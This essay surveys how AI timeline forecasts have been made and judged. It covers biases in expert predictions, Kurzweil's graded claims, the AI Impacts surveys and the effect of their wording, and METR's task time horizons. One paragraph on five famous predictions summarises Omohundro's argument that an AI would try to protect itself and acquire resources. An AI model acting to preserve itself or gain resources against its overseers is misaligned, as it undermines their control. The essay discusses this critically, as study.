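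Neither the scatter of dates nor the bunching depends on the faulty column, although Armstrong now found the bunching in every group except the "others". The resemblance between old and new predictions mostly holds too. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares statements from before and after 2000 and finds similar distributions, apart from a handful of more optimistic statements made before 1980. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait is 0.13. If forecasters had kept to a fixed date, the wait would have shrunk by a year every year, and the correlation would have been strongly negative.

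### Optimists enter the field, and short dates get published

AGI researchers may expect human-level machine intelligence about two decades sooner than other AI researchers because they know more about it. They may also have chosen the field because they were already optimistic. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this selection effect is probably real, even if everyone reasons well.

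Suppose students' guesses about how long AI will take are spread evenly between 20 and 100 years, with an average of 60. If only those who expect it within 60 years enter the field, the average guess within it is 40 years. The experts' average is then 20 years earlier than the students', even though no student has changed their mind or made an error.

AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on selection bias, because greater knowledge could explain some or all of them. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes the leaders of AI companies as too optimistic but still among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress. A person can be optimistic for bad reasons and still be right, so selection bias is a reason to widen the range of predicted dates as well as to move it later.

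Predictions that AI will arrive soon are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the other five have no reason to. Anyone who collects predictions from these books will find only the five early ones.

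The people who compile a database can add a similar bias. Kurzweil once bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The MIRI database included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's, because "not by 2029" gives no date for AI. It also included several forecasts of exactly 70 years from people who had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". Only the "within 70 years" answers were included.

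Surveys largely avoid these problems because people answer whether or not they have something exciting to announce. AI Impacts found that median dates in surveys were less than a decade later than those in public statements, and it uses this gap as a rough estimate of the publication effect. However, most surveys also went to AI researchers, so their results still reflect the effect of optimists entering the field.

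### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

Michael Shermer suspected that forecasters place the event they predict just before their own deaths. Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine named this idea the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, and Joel Garreau, a technology writer.

The best evidence that forecasters predict these events within their own lifetimes is an anecdote Kelly heard from Brooks, and nobody kept the data. Maes reportedly looked up everyone who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and plotted the predicted dates against the year each forecaster would turn seventy. The two matched every time. Kelly's own small search, on predictions of the singularity, showed only that many people expect it within their lifetimes.

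The MIRI database gives little support for the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of them, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of death, about 18% would have fallen in that range. The law also implies that a person of seventy should predict a much shorter wait than a person of thirty, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* finds a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

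Each result could be true of a different kind of prediction. Copying a person's mind into a computer might save them from death, so people have an obvious motive to expect it within their lifetimes. Human-level machine intelligence would not directly save anyone. The law may therefore hold for predictions of mind copying but not for predictions of human-level machine intelligence, though without Maes's data nobody can check whether it holds for mind copying.

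### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, to inform its decisions about funding work on AI risk. From a chart of all the published forecasts, he judged by eye that the median predicted date had moved about one year later with each calendar year. Forecasters always seemed to place human-level machine intelligence between 10 and 50 years ahead.

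He suggested that someone who has no idea when a technology will arrive may feel that less than 10 years is too soon without a clear path to it, and that more than 50 years is overconfident unless there is some specific obstacle. An honest guess would then fall between 10 and 50 years away, whatever year it was made. This explanation doesn't assume that forecasters want to live forever or expect to retire before their predictions can be checked. Muehlhauser proposed testing it on old forecasts of other technologies, such as space flight and quantum computers.

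The drift has since reversed. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date for HLMI was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey one year before. A habit of saying "in a few decades" can't explain a change that large, so respondents were probably reacting to new AI systems.

The chart also represents fewer independent opinions than it seems to. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Many of these forecasters also knew Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware projections, which may partly explain any agreement between those projections and expert opinion.

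Muehlhauser tried to find out why informed people disagreed so much, with little success. Forecasters rarely published enough of their reasoning to show which step was in dispute. In conversation he could sometimes change people's minds about one part of the argument, such as how much past failures should count, but they rarely changed their predicted date. He concluded that the arguments people gave, including his own, might have little to do with how they arrived at their dates.

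His own forecast gave a 70% chance that human-level machine intelligence would arrive in 10 to 120 years, between 2026 and 2136. He defined it as a machine that could match the median worker in 95% of occupations after six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the cost. He was confident that no such machine would exist within ten years, and he was right, because in 2026 no robot can do most physical jobs. But such a wide range is of limited use for planning.

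### Five famous predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, repeated the mistaken finding about experts. This doesn't affect the main part of their paper, because there they examine five well-known predictions individually and consider how each would have looked to a careful reader when it was made.

The oldest is the 1955 proposal for a summer conference at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Ten researchers would spend two months studying how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. The organizers included John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They had built real machines and divided the problem sensibly, and Armstrong and colleagues think a reader in 1955 would have had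 every reason to trust them. Yet the problems took many decades. The organizers could use language and concepts themselves, and wrongly assumed that they could therefore describe them to a computer. But their prediction was less extravagant than its reputation, because they promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems that summer.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in computing when he wrote *Alchemy and AI* for RAND in 1965. He argued that AI research went through a cycle of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty. He also predicted that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and anything that depended on context, and they did for decades. But he was wrong to suggest that digital computers were close to their limit and that intelligent machines would need some other technology. Armstrong and colleagues believe that readers in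 1965 could reasonably have dismissed him as an outsider. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time, but says he can't be sure.

John Searle's "Chinese room" of 1980 is a philosophical argument with no forecast in it, but Armstrong and colleagues draw predictions from the intuitions behind it. Searle imagines himself locked in a room, following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese. His answers are perfect but he understands none of it, and he concludes that a computer following a program wouldn't understand either. One prediction is that programs built from symbols with labels like "red" and "block" would fail, because a label doesn't give the program any grasp of what red is. Researchers largely abandoned that approach. Another is that a team using brain-like components would build a convincing machine before a team using ordinary computers.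 In 2014 it was too early to judge, but the language models that have since passed five-minute Turing tests run on ordinary digital chips. Searle might have rejected both predictions, since he put no limit on what a computer could appear to do.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that an AI built only to play chess would still try to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources, because these help with almost any goal. Armstrong and colleagues accept that an AI could behave this way but are less convinced that most would. They point out that many intelligent people turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational. They recommend treating the argument as a simplified model, like an economist's supply and demand curves.

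They conclude from these cases and Kurzweil's that predictors are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than intuition. The sample is weak support for either rule, because all five predictions were famous, and a cautious forecast that came roughly true would have been much less likely to become famous. The cases illustrate some ways forecasts go wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

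### Grading Kurzweil's list for 2009

Kurzweil is the only one of the five who supplied a long list of checkable predictions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009 in detail, and Armstrong and colleagues split this description into 172 statements. As Armstrong explained in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, 18 people volunteered on two internet forums to grade them, and nine did so. Each worked through the statements in a random order and accepted anything that had come true by 2011. They made 531 judgments in all:

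| Verdict | Share of judgments |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Could not decide | 11% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |

A second group of volunteers, on a site called Youtopia, rated the statements more harshly. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that they judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false, though they did not work in random order. Kurzweil rated his own predictions far more generously. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he divided the list into 108 predictions and rated 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in total.

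Part of the gap comes from how each side counted predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the nine volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that local roads would change little. Many of the predictions also depend on one another. If computers had not become smaller, for example, a series of predictions about wearable computers would all have been wrong.

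A score of 42% is also hard to interpret without knowing what other people would have scored. Easy predictions almost always come true, but Kurzweil's were often specific enough to fail, so Armstrong and colleagues call the result impressive, though they acknowledge that this is a subjective judgment. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found them also hard to assess, because many were too vague to score.

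Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book, did worse. A panel of 34 volunteers graded 105 statements, and about half of their judgments were a flat "false". The five statements they all rejected concerned virtual reality or three-dimensional images of people.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested Kurzweil's general theory, the law of accelerating returns, which he applies to both evolution and technology. They imagined small changes to history, such as an industrial revolution in ancient Greece or a second, worse Black Death in Europe. These changes would have moved the dates on Kurzweil's curve by centuries, so the curve can't be a law of nature unless historians are badly wrong about what was possible. The trend in computing did much better on the same test, because it is hard to imagine a plausible recent history in which a technological civilization continued but computers did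 not improve exponentially.

The grading therefore gives more reason to trust Kurzweil's later dates where they depend on his extrapolation of computing power than where they depend on his judgment of how people will use it. His high opinion of his own results is another reason for caution, because forecasters can't learn from mistakes they don't recognize.

### What disagreement and missed dates prove

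If 95 people name widely different years for the same event, most of them must be wrong. The size of their errors has a minimum that anyone can calculate without knowing the true date. Let the forecasts have an average *m* and a standard deviation *s*, and let the event happen in year *T*. Then

average squared error = *s*² + (*m* − *T*)².

The second term can't be negative, so the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is at least *s*. In the MIRI database, *s* is 26 years even after Armstrong and colleagues leave out every date beyond 2100. The typical error of the remaining forecasts is therefore at least 26 years, no matter when human-level machine intelligence arrives.

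The error of the average forecast is the distance between *m* and *T*, and the spread does not limit how small or large it can be. Suppose five people predict 2030, 2040, 2060, 2080 and 2090. Their average is 2060 and their standard deviation is about 23 years. If the machine arrives in 2060, the average is exactly right, although four of the five people are wrong by 20 years or more. If it arrives in 2100, the average is wrong by 40 years, even though the spread is the same.

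An average of the forecasts is useful if their errors are independent, because guesses that are too early then partly cancel guesses that are too late. Averaging does not remove errors that forecasters share, and the database probably contains many of these, since 70% of its forecasts come from three groups and it includes optimists more often than pessimists. AI Impacts guesses that AI forecasts are less reliable than many kinds of prediction but "still potentially fairly informative". That seems about right, provided that readers correct for the optimism.

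The spread of dates also makes the disagreement look larger than it was, to the extent that people were predicting different events. Kruel asked AI researchers about machines "roughly as good as humans". Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on the same principles as people, regardless of what it can do. Nils Nilsson took it to mean a machine that can do about 80% of human jobs.

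All 15 of the predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 were wrong. Any date that passes before human-level machine intelligence arrives is bound to be wrong, so the failure rate among these predictions would have been 100% even if the other 80 forecasts were excellent.

A missed date can make a later one more likely. Say a forecaster in 1960 gives a 20% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 1980, 40% between 1980 and 2040, and 40% for later or never. When 1980 passes without it, the chance that it will come between 1980 and 2040 rises from 40% to 50%, and so does the chance of later or never. The total chance of arrival by 2040 still falls, from 60% to 50%.

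The calculation changes if the failure also shows that the problem is harder than the forecaster believed. Herbert Simon expected machines to do any human work within twenty years because a few early programs had handled well-defined problems. When those programs could not handle ordinary language or a cluttered room, that was a reason to doubt other forecasts based on a few impressive demonstrations, but not the forecasts of respondents to Michie's 1972 survey who expected to wait more than fifty years.

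## 2012 to 2024: surveys of AI researchers and the effect of wording

Donald Michie's 1972 survey had few successors until the 2010s, when researchers began asking AI specialists for probabilities as well as dates. Probabilities are easier to compare than the vague phrases in older predictions. The new surveys also showed that similar groups of people give very different dates when the question changes slightly, a problem that had been hidden in collections of quotations.

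The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early one in 2012 and 2013. As Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the median respondent saw even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 of them (31%) replied:

| Group | Invited | Replied | Even odds by |
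|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 |

The AGI researchers were the most likely to reply and supplied 42% of the answers, so the overall median is the same as theirs. The other three groups chose dates about a decade later. The average of all the answers was later still, at 2081, because a few very distant dates raise an average much more than a median.

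### Larger samples and a higher bar

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed a broader group, everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 people replied. They set a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom, who had asked about "most human professions". They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and separately about full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. They repeated the survey in 2022, and again in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues instead of two.

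In late 2019, a different team surveyed researchers about machines that can do every or almost every task people can currently do (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016.

| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Even odds of high-level or human-level machine intelligence | Even odds of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2013, Müller and Bostrom | 170 (31%) | 2040 | – |
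| 2016, Grace and others | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 524 (17%) | 2060 | – |
| 2022, AI Impacts | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023, AI Impacts | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date in the table isn't comparable with the rest because it is for a lower standard, which machines might meet decades earlier. The change from 2040 to 2061 therefore doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic between 2013 and 2016.

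Even the 2023 answers are three years old and came less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited 2047 as the median from the most recent large survey, because AI Impacts did not publish the results of its December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers until that September. According to Todd, the median date those researchers gave for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054, which turned out to be 28 years too late.

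### From three answers to a curve

In the AI Impacts surveys, the organizers calculated the published dates from each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability.

Take two invented respondents, Dora and Emil. Dora gets the version with fixed probabilities. She answers that the chance of HLMI will reach 10% in 3 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 66 years. Emil gets the version with fixed years, and gives HLMI an 8% chance within 10 years, 16% within 20 and 35% within 50. The calculation has three steps:

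1. Fit a curve to each person's answers. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale, and a computer finds the values that bring the curve closest to the three points. Dora's and Emil's answers both happen to fit the simplest shape, in which the chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*) and *m* is the median. For Dora *m* is 20 years, and for Emil it is 80.
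2. Average the two curves year by year. Within 10 years, Dora's curve gives 29% and Emil's gives 8%, so the combined chance is 19%.
3. Find where the combined curve reaches 50%. This happens after 37 years, when Dora's curve stands at 72% and Emil's at 28%.

Averaging their years instead of their probabilities gives different dates from the same answers:

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
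|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 3 years | 20 years | 66 years |
| Emil | 12 years | 80 years | 266 years |
| Average of the probabilities | 5 years | 37 years | 187 years |
| Average of the years | 8 years | 50 years | 166 years |

Emil never mentioned 80 years or any chance above 35%. Both come from extending the fitted curve past his last answer. If he believes that the chance will never exceed 40%, the curve is badly wrong about his view. The combined median would barely change, because it falls at 37 years, between two points that Emil did give. But the combined curve would never reach 90%, because the average of the two chances could not exceed 70%.

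At the early end, the combined curve mostly reflects Dora. She gives a 16% chance within 5 years and he gives 4%, which average to 10%. The combined figure in the 2023 survey could also hide disagreement. Grace and colleagues found a combined 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which could mean that nearly everyone gave it about a 10% chance, or that a tenth of the respondents were sure of it and the rest ruled it out.

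### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to find out how much these choices matter. Weinstein-Raun (2024) announced the work in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, along with open-source code that lets anyone repeat the analysis with different choices.

Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass exactly through each person's three points, and the combined results hardly changed. This can happen because the middle of a combined curve often lies where people gave actual answers, as Dora and Emil show.

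How to combine the curves is harder to settle. Grace and colleagues used the mean. Adamczewski considered that reasonable but chose the median respondent's probability for each year. The median gives the same result whether the analyst combines probabilities or years, and it gives less influence to people with extreme views. If five people put the chance of HLMI by some year at 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 95%, the mean is 36% and the median is 20%.

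His biggest change was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two ways of asking about one event and to pool the answers. In the pooled results, the median expert gave a 20% chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The published HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047, so the same survey can give either a 50% or a 20% chance for nearly the same year, depending on the analysis.

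The experts disagreed too widely for a single year to represent their views, even when their answers were pooled. A quarter of them gave human-level machine intelligence a 1% chance or less of arriving by 2048, while another quarter gave it a chance of 60% or more.

### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

AI Impacts assigned the two versions of the question at random, so the two halves of the sample should have held similar opinions. In 2023, the half who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, 17 years away, while the half who named probabilities put that date at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

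In their 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues consistently found that respondents who named probabilities gave later dates than those who named years. They don't establish why. One plausible reason is that people asked about the next 10 years choose a small number such as 5% or 10%, because few like to say that a revolution is probable within a decade. Those who want to be consistent then raise the figure only gradually for 20 and 50 years. By contrast, asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% assumes that it gets that high, so a person who doubts this has to write an absurdly distant year or "never".

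If so, one version of the question pushes people toward doubt and the other toward belief. The best the organizers could do was use both and report the difference.

### Tasks in 2047, occupations in 2116

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. Their combined even-odds dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, 69 years apart. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so it isn't specific to one sample.

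Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues have no firm explanation for the gap between them, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that nothing seriously disrupts science. Those who answered the FAOL question could allow for disruption, which would delay automation. The HLMI curve rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so it is probably near 30% in 2037, when the FAOL curve reaches only 10%. To explain the whole gap, disruption would have to cut the chance by about two-thirds within 14 years, and it is hard to believe that the average researcher expected that.

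The earlier questions may matter more. Before giving a date for FAOL, people estimated when machines could take over the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go and estimated a date for it, so they already had a hard case in mind when they reached the question about all occupations.

This changes the answer because the date for "all" occupations is the date for the last one. Suppose ten occupations each have an even chance of becoming automatable within 30 years, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do so is 1 in 1,024. The true effect is smaller because real occupations are linked. A better robot hand, for example, would help with both surgery and plumbing. But the last occupation will still become automatable well after a typical one. The same logic applies to "every task"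 in the definition of HLMI, but that question doesn't prompt people to look for the task that is hardest to automate, and many probably picture a machine that is generally as good as a person.

Some respondents may also have confused feasibility with adoption, as Sarma and colleagues did when they summarized the FAOL result. The word "occupation" brings to mind employers, licenses, unions and patients who want a human doctor.

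The two curves are 10 years apart at the 10% level (2027 against 2037) but 69 years apart at the 50% level. This pattern fits a minority who think some job will not be automated for centuries better than it fits a general tendency to add a few decades. A general tendency would have delayed the 10% date by decades too. If 40% of respondents give FAOL practically no chance within a hundred years, the other 60% have to average 83% before the combined curve reaches 50%. A minority can therefore delay the 50% date by decades while hardly affecting the 10% date.

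These explanations are compatible, and the published answers aren't enough to distinguish between them. A future survey could do so by asking one random group about the last occupation before asking about HLMI. If that group's HLMI date moved toward 2116, question order would be the main cause.

In its account of the 2022 survey, AI Impacts noted that the headline date was probably earlier than an overall estimate from the same data would be, because it left out the answers about occupations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, stresses that "every task" is a high bar. A machine could transform the economy and still not count as HLMI because people were better at a handful of things. The HLMI date may therefore be too early as a summary of researchers' beliefs about full automation and too late as a guide to when AI will start to matter.

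### How the dates moved

Wording can't account for a change between two surveys that use the same questions, which makes the movements more informative than the dates.

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38. A sound forecast should change this way when nothing surprising happens. Forecasters in collections of older predictions tended instead to put human-level machine intelligence a fixed number of years away, whatever the date of the prediction.

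Zhang and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction when they surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019. As a group, these respondents moved their date from 2062 to 2076, so their expected wait grew from 46 years to 57. This is the only one of these comparisons that follows the same individuals, which rules out a change in who answered. But the group was small and the shift was not statistically significant, so it could easily be chance. New respondents in 2019 gave dates close to those of the 2016 survey.

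Between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. AI Impacts calls this period "an eventful fourteen months". It included the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

Grace and colleagues tested whether the HLMI dates had really moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Among people who received the fixed-probabilities version, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 tries if opinion had not changed. People who named probabilities gave the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, but even that was shorter than the combined 37 years of 2022. The larger sample did not cause the change, since researchers from the four added venues gave similar answers to researchers from the original two.

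It is less clear why the respondents changed their forecasts. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about specific tasks, and on average those dates moved only one year earlier, with 11 of them moving later. If respondents had revised their view of AI step by step, the dates for the tasks and for human-level machine intelligence should have moved by more similar amounts. Perhaps they saw one system do many different things passably well and concluded that general ability was easier to achieve than they had believed, even if some particular tasks were not. Or the public excitement of 2023 may have affected their general impression of AI more than their judgment of particular problems. Later progress favors the first explanation, but the survey can't rule out the second.

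Part of the 48-year shift in the FAOL date reflects how flat the combined curve is, so opinion changed less than the shift suggests. Where the curve rises only a few percentage points in a decade, a small rise in everyone's probabilities moves the 50% point by decades. For the same reason, the FAOL date had moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, from 2136 to 2164, while the HLMI date stayed the same.

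### What respondents expected after HLMI

Grace and colleagues also asked about the step from human-level machines to a singularity. They presented the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct.

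Respondents were more cautious on other questions. Their median estimate of the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. Their median estimate for AI vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. These estimates had hardly changed since 2016, when the 60% estimate was 50%. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had also given a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years, and 75% within thirty.

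These views are compatible, since five years lies between two and thirty. By these answers, the typical researcher expects decades of fast progress after human-level machines rather than an explosion, but takes the possibility of an explosion seriously. The answers also show that the big change in 2023 was in when researchers expected HLMI to arrive, while their views on what would follow stayed the same.

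### Who answers

About 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not take part. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

The potential error is large. Suppose the 15% who replied gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by some year, while the 85% who didn't reply would have said 30%. The true average for everyone invited would be 33%. A bigger sample doesn't reduce this error. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 one, which roughly halves the statistical uncertainty about the average view of people who tend to respond, but provides no information about those who don't.

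The organizers answer by comparing respondents with non-respondents, using facts they could look up about both groups. Grace and colleagues report that most kinds of researcher took part at similar rates, but that senior people were an exception. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invited researchers in general. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) adds that low response rates are normal in this field, and cites another survey of AI researchers that was 53% larger but had a 4% response rate.

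These checks are useful, and more than most surveys offer, but they cover facts such as citations, not opinions. Two researchers with the same job, country and number of citations may differ in how interesting they find the future of AI, and the more interested one is more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The objection probably applies more to the questions about risk, which ask directly about concern, than to the dates. People who think human-level machines are near have a reason to respond, but so do people who are tired of that claim.

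In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had taken it in North America. In 2016 the Asian group's even-odds date was 30 years away and the North American group's was 74. The headline date could therefore shift by a decade or more between surveys just because the mix of respondents changed. Nobody has explained the difference. Knowledge of machine learning probably doesn't explain it, since the two groups presumably share that knowledge.

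### Are researchers the right people to ask?

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and that nobody should treat the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. Most of these researchers work on a narrow technical problem. The arrival of HLMI also depends on investment, chip supply and robotics, and a specialist in image compression, for example, may know little more about these than any other well-read person.

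The organizers respond that researchers' familiarity with the technology still makes their forecasts somewhat informative, and that the survey is one piece of evidence among several. Todd found that superforecasters, the obvious alternative, underestimated recent progress by more than AI experts did.

Contradictory answers are a more serious worry than a lack of forecasting skill. In the 2023 survey, asking directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gives 24 years, while asking about full automation of labor (FAOL) gives 93. Hanson's method, which extends the pace of progress in each respondent's own area, gives a median of 19 years, without allowing for the acceleration that 60% of respondents had noticed. Mowshowitz calls the survey "Full of Contradictions", and a skeptic could conclude that researchers' opinions on the subject aren't worth collecting.

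Because AI Impacts gave different questions to different people, the gap between 2047 and 2116 is mostly between groups, and few individuals can have contradicted themselves so starkly. Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and formed one on the spot from whatever the question brought to their attention. Psychologists find the same thing when they ask people about many unfamiliar quantities. Estimates formed this way still contain information. Hardly anyone gave a date in the next two years or ruled out the next hundred, and when the evidence changed in 2023, every version of the question produced earlier dates than before.

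The organizers published both dates, but people who quote the survey usually give only one. Adamczewski found that reports mention the HLMI result far more often than the FAOL one. Readers who see only "even odds by 2047" won't learn that other researchers from the same conferences, asked in the same month about occupations instead of tasks, gave even odds by 2116.

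## 2022 to 2026: short-range forecasts checked against events

Since 2022, several groups have collected short-range forecasts about AI, many of which can now be scored. Most concern benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI models. Nobody can yet score the longer-range forecasts that machines will be able to do every human task by 2047 and every human job by 2116.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

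A benchmark score stops being informative once models solve nearly every problem. METR's time horizon stays informative for longer because its tasks take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. One task is to speed up trade-execution software by writing special code for graphics chips, while keeping all of the software's functions. This takes people about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

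METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the model's chance of success is roughly

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with *h* = 8 hours and *b* = 1. It succeeds at 89% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is therefore eight hours and its 80% horizon is two.

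AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean that the model works for eight hours. It also does not mean that the model can replace an employee for a day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can score them automatically. The people METR times are also new to each task, so they take longer than somebody who already knows the code. A model's success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length every time and never solved another third.

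In METR's original paper of March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, meaning they completed about half of the tasks that take a person that long. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now manage tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

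The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to show that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

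Even people who follow this trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and now works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for its predecessor. Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this estimate was very rough, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

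Some forecasts have overestimated progress. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached just over a quarter of that.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They worked partly in teams, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

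By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. One was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average chance each group had assigned to this and three other AI outcomes:

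| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts gave the Olympiad outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The other three outcomes add little evidence that the experts understood AI better, because all four had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models. Multiplying each column gives a 0.2% chance of all four outcomes for the experts and a chance 65 times smaller for the superforecasters, but this assumes the outcomes were independent, so the ratio greatly overstates the evidence.

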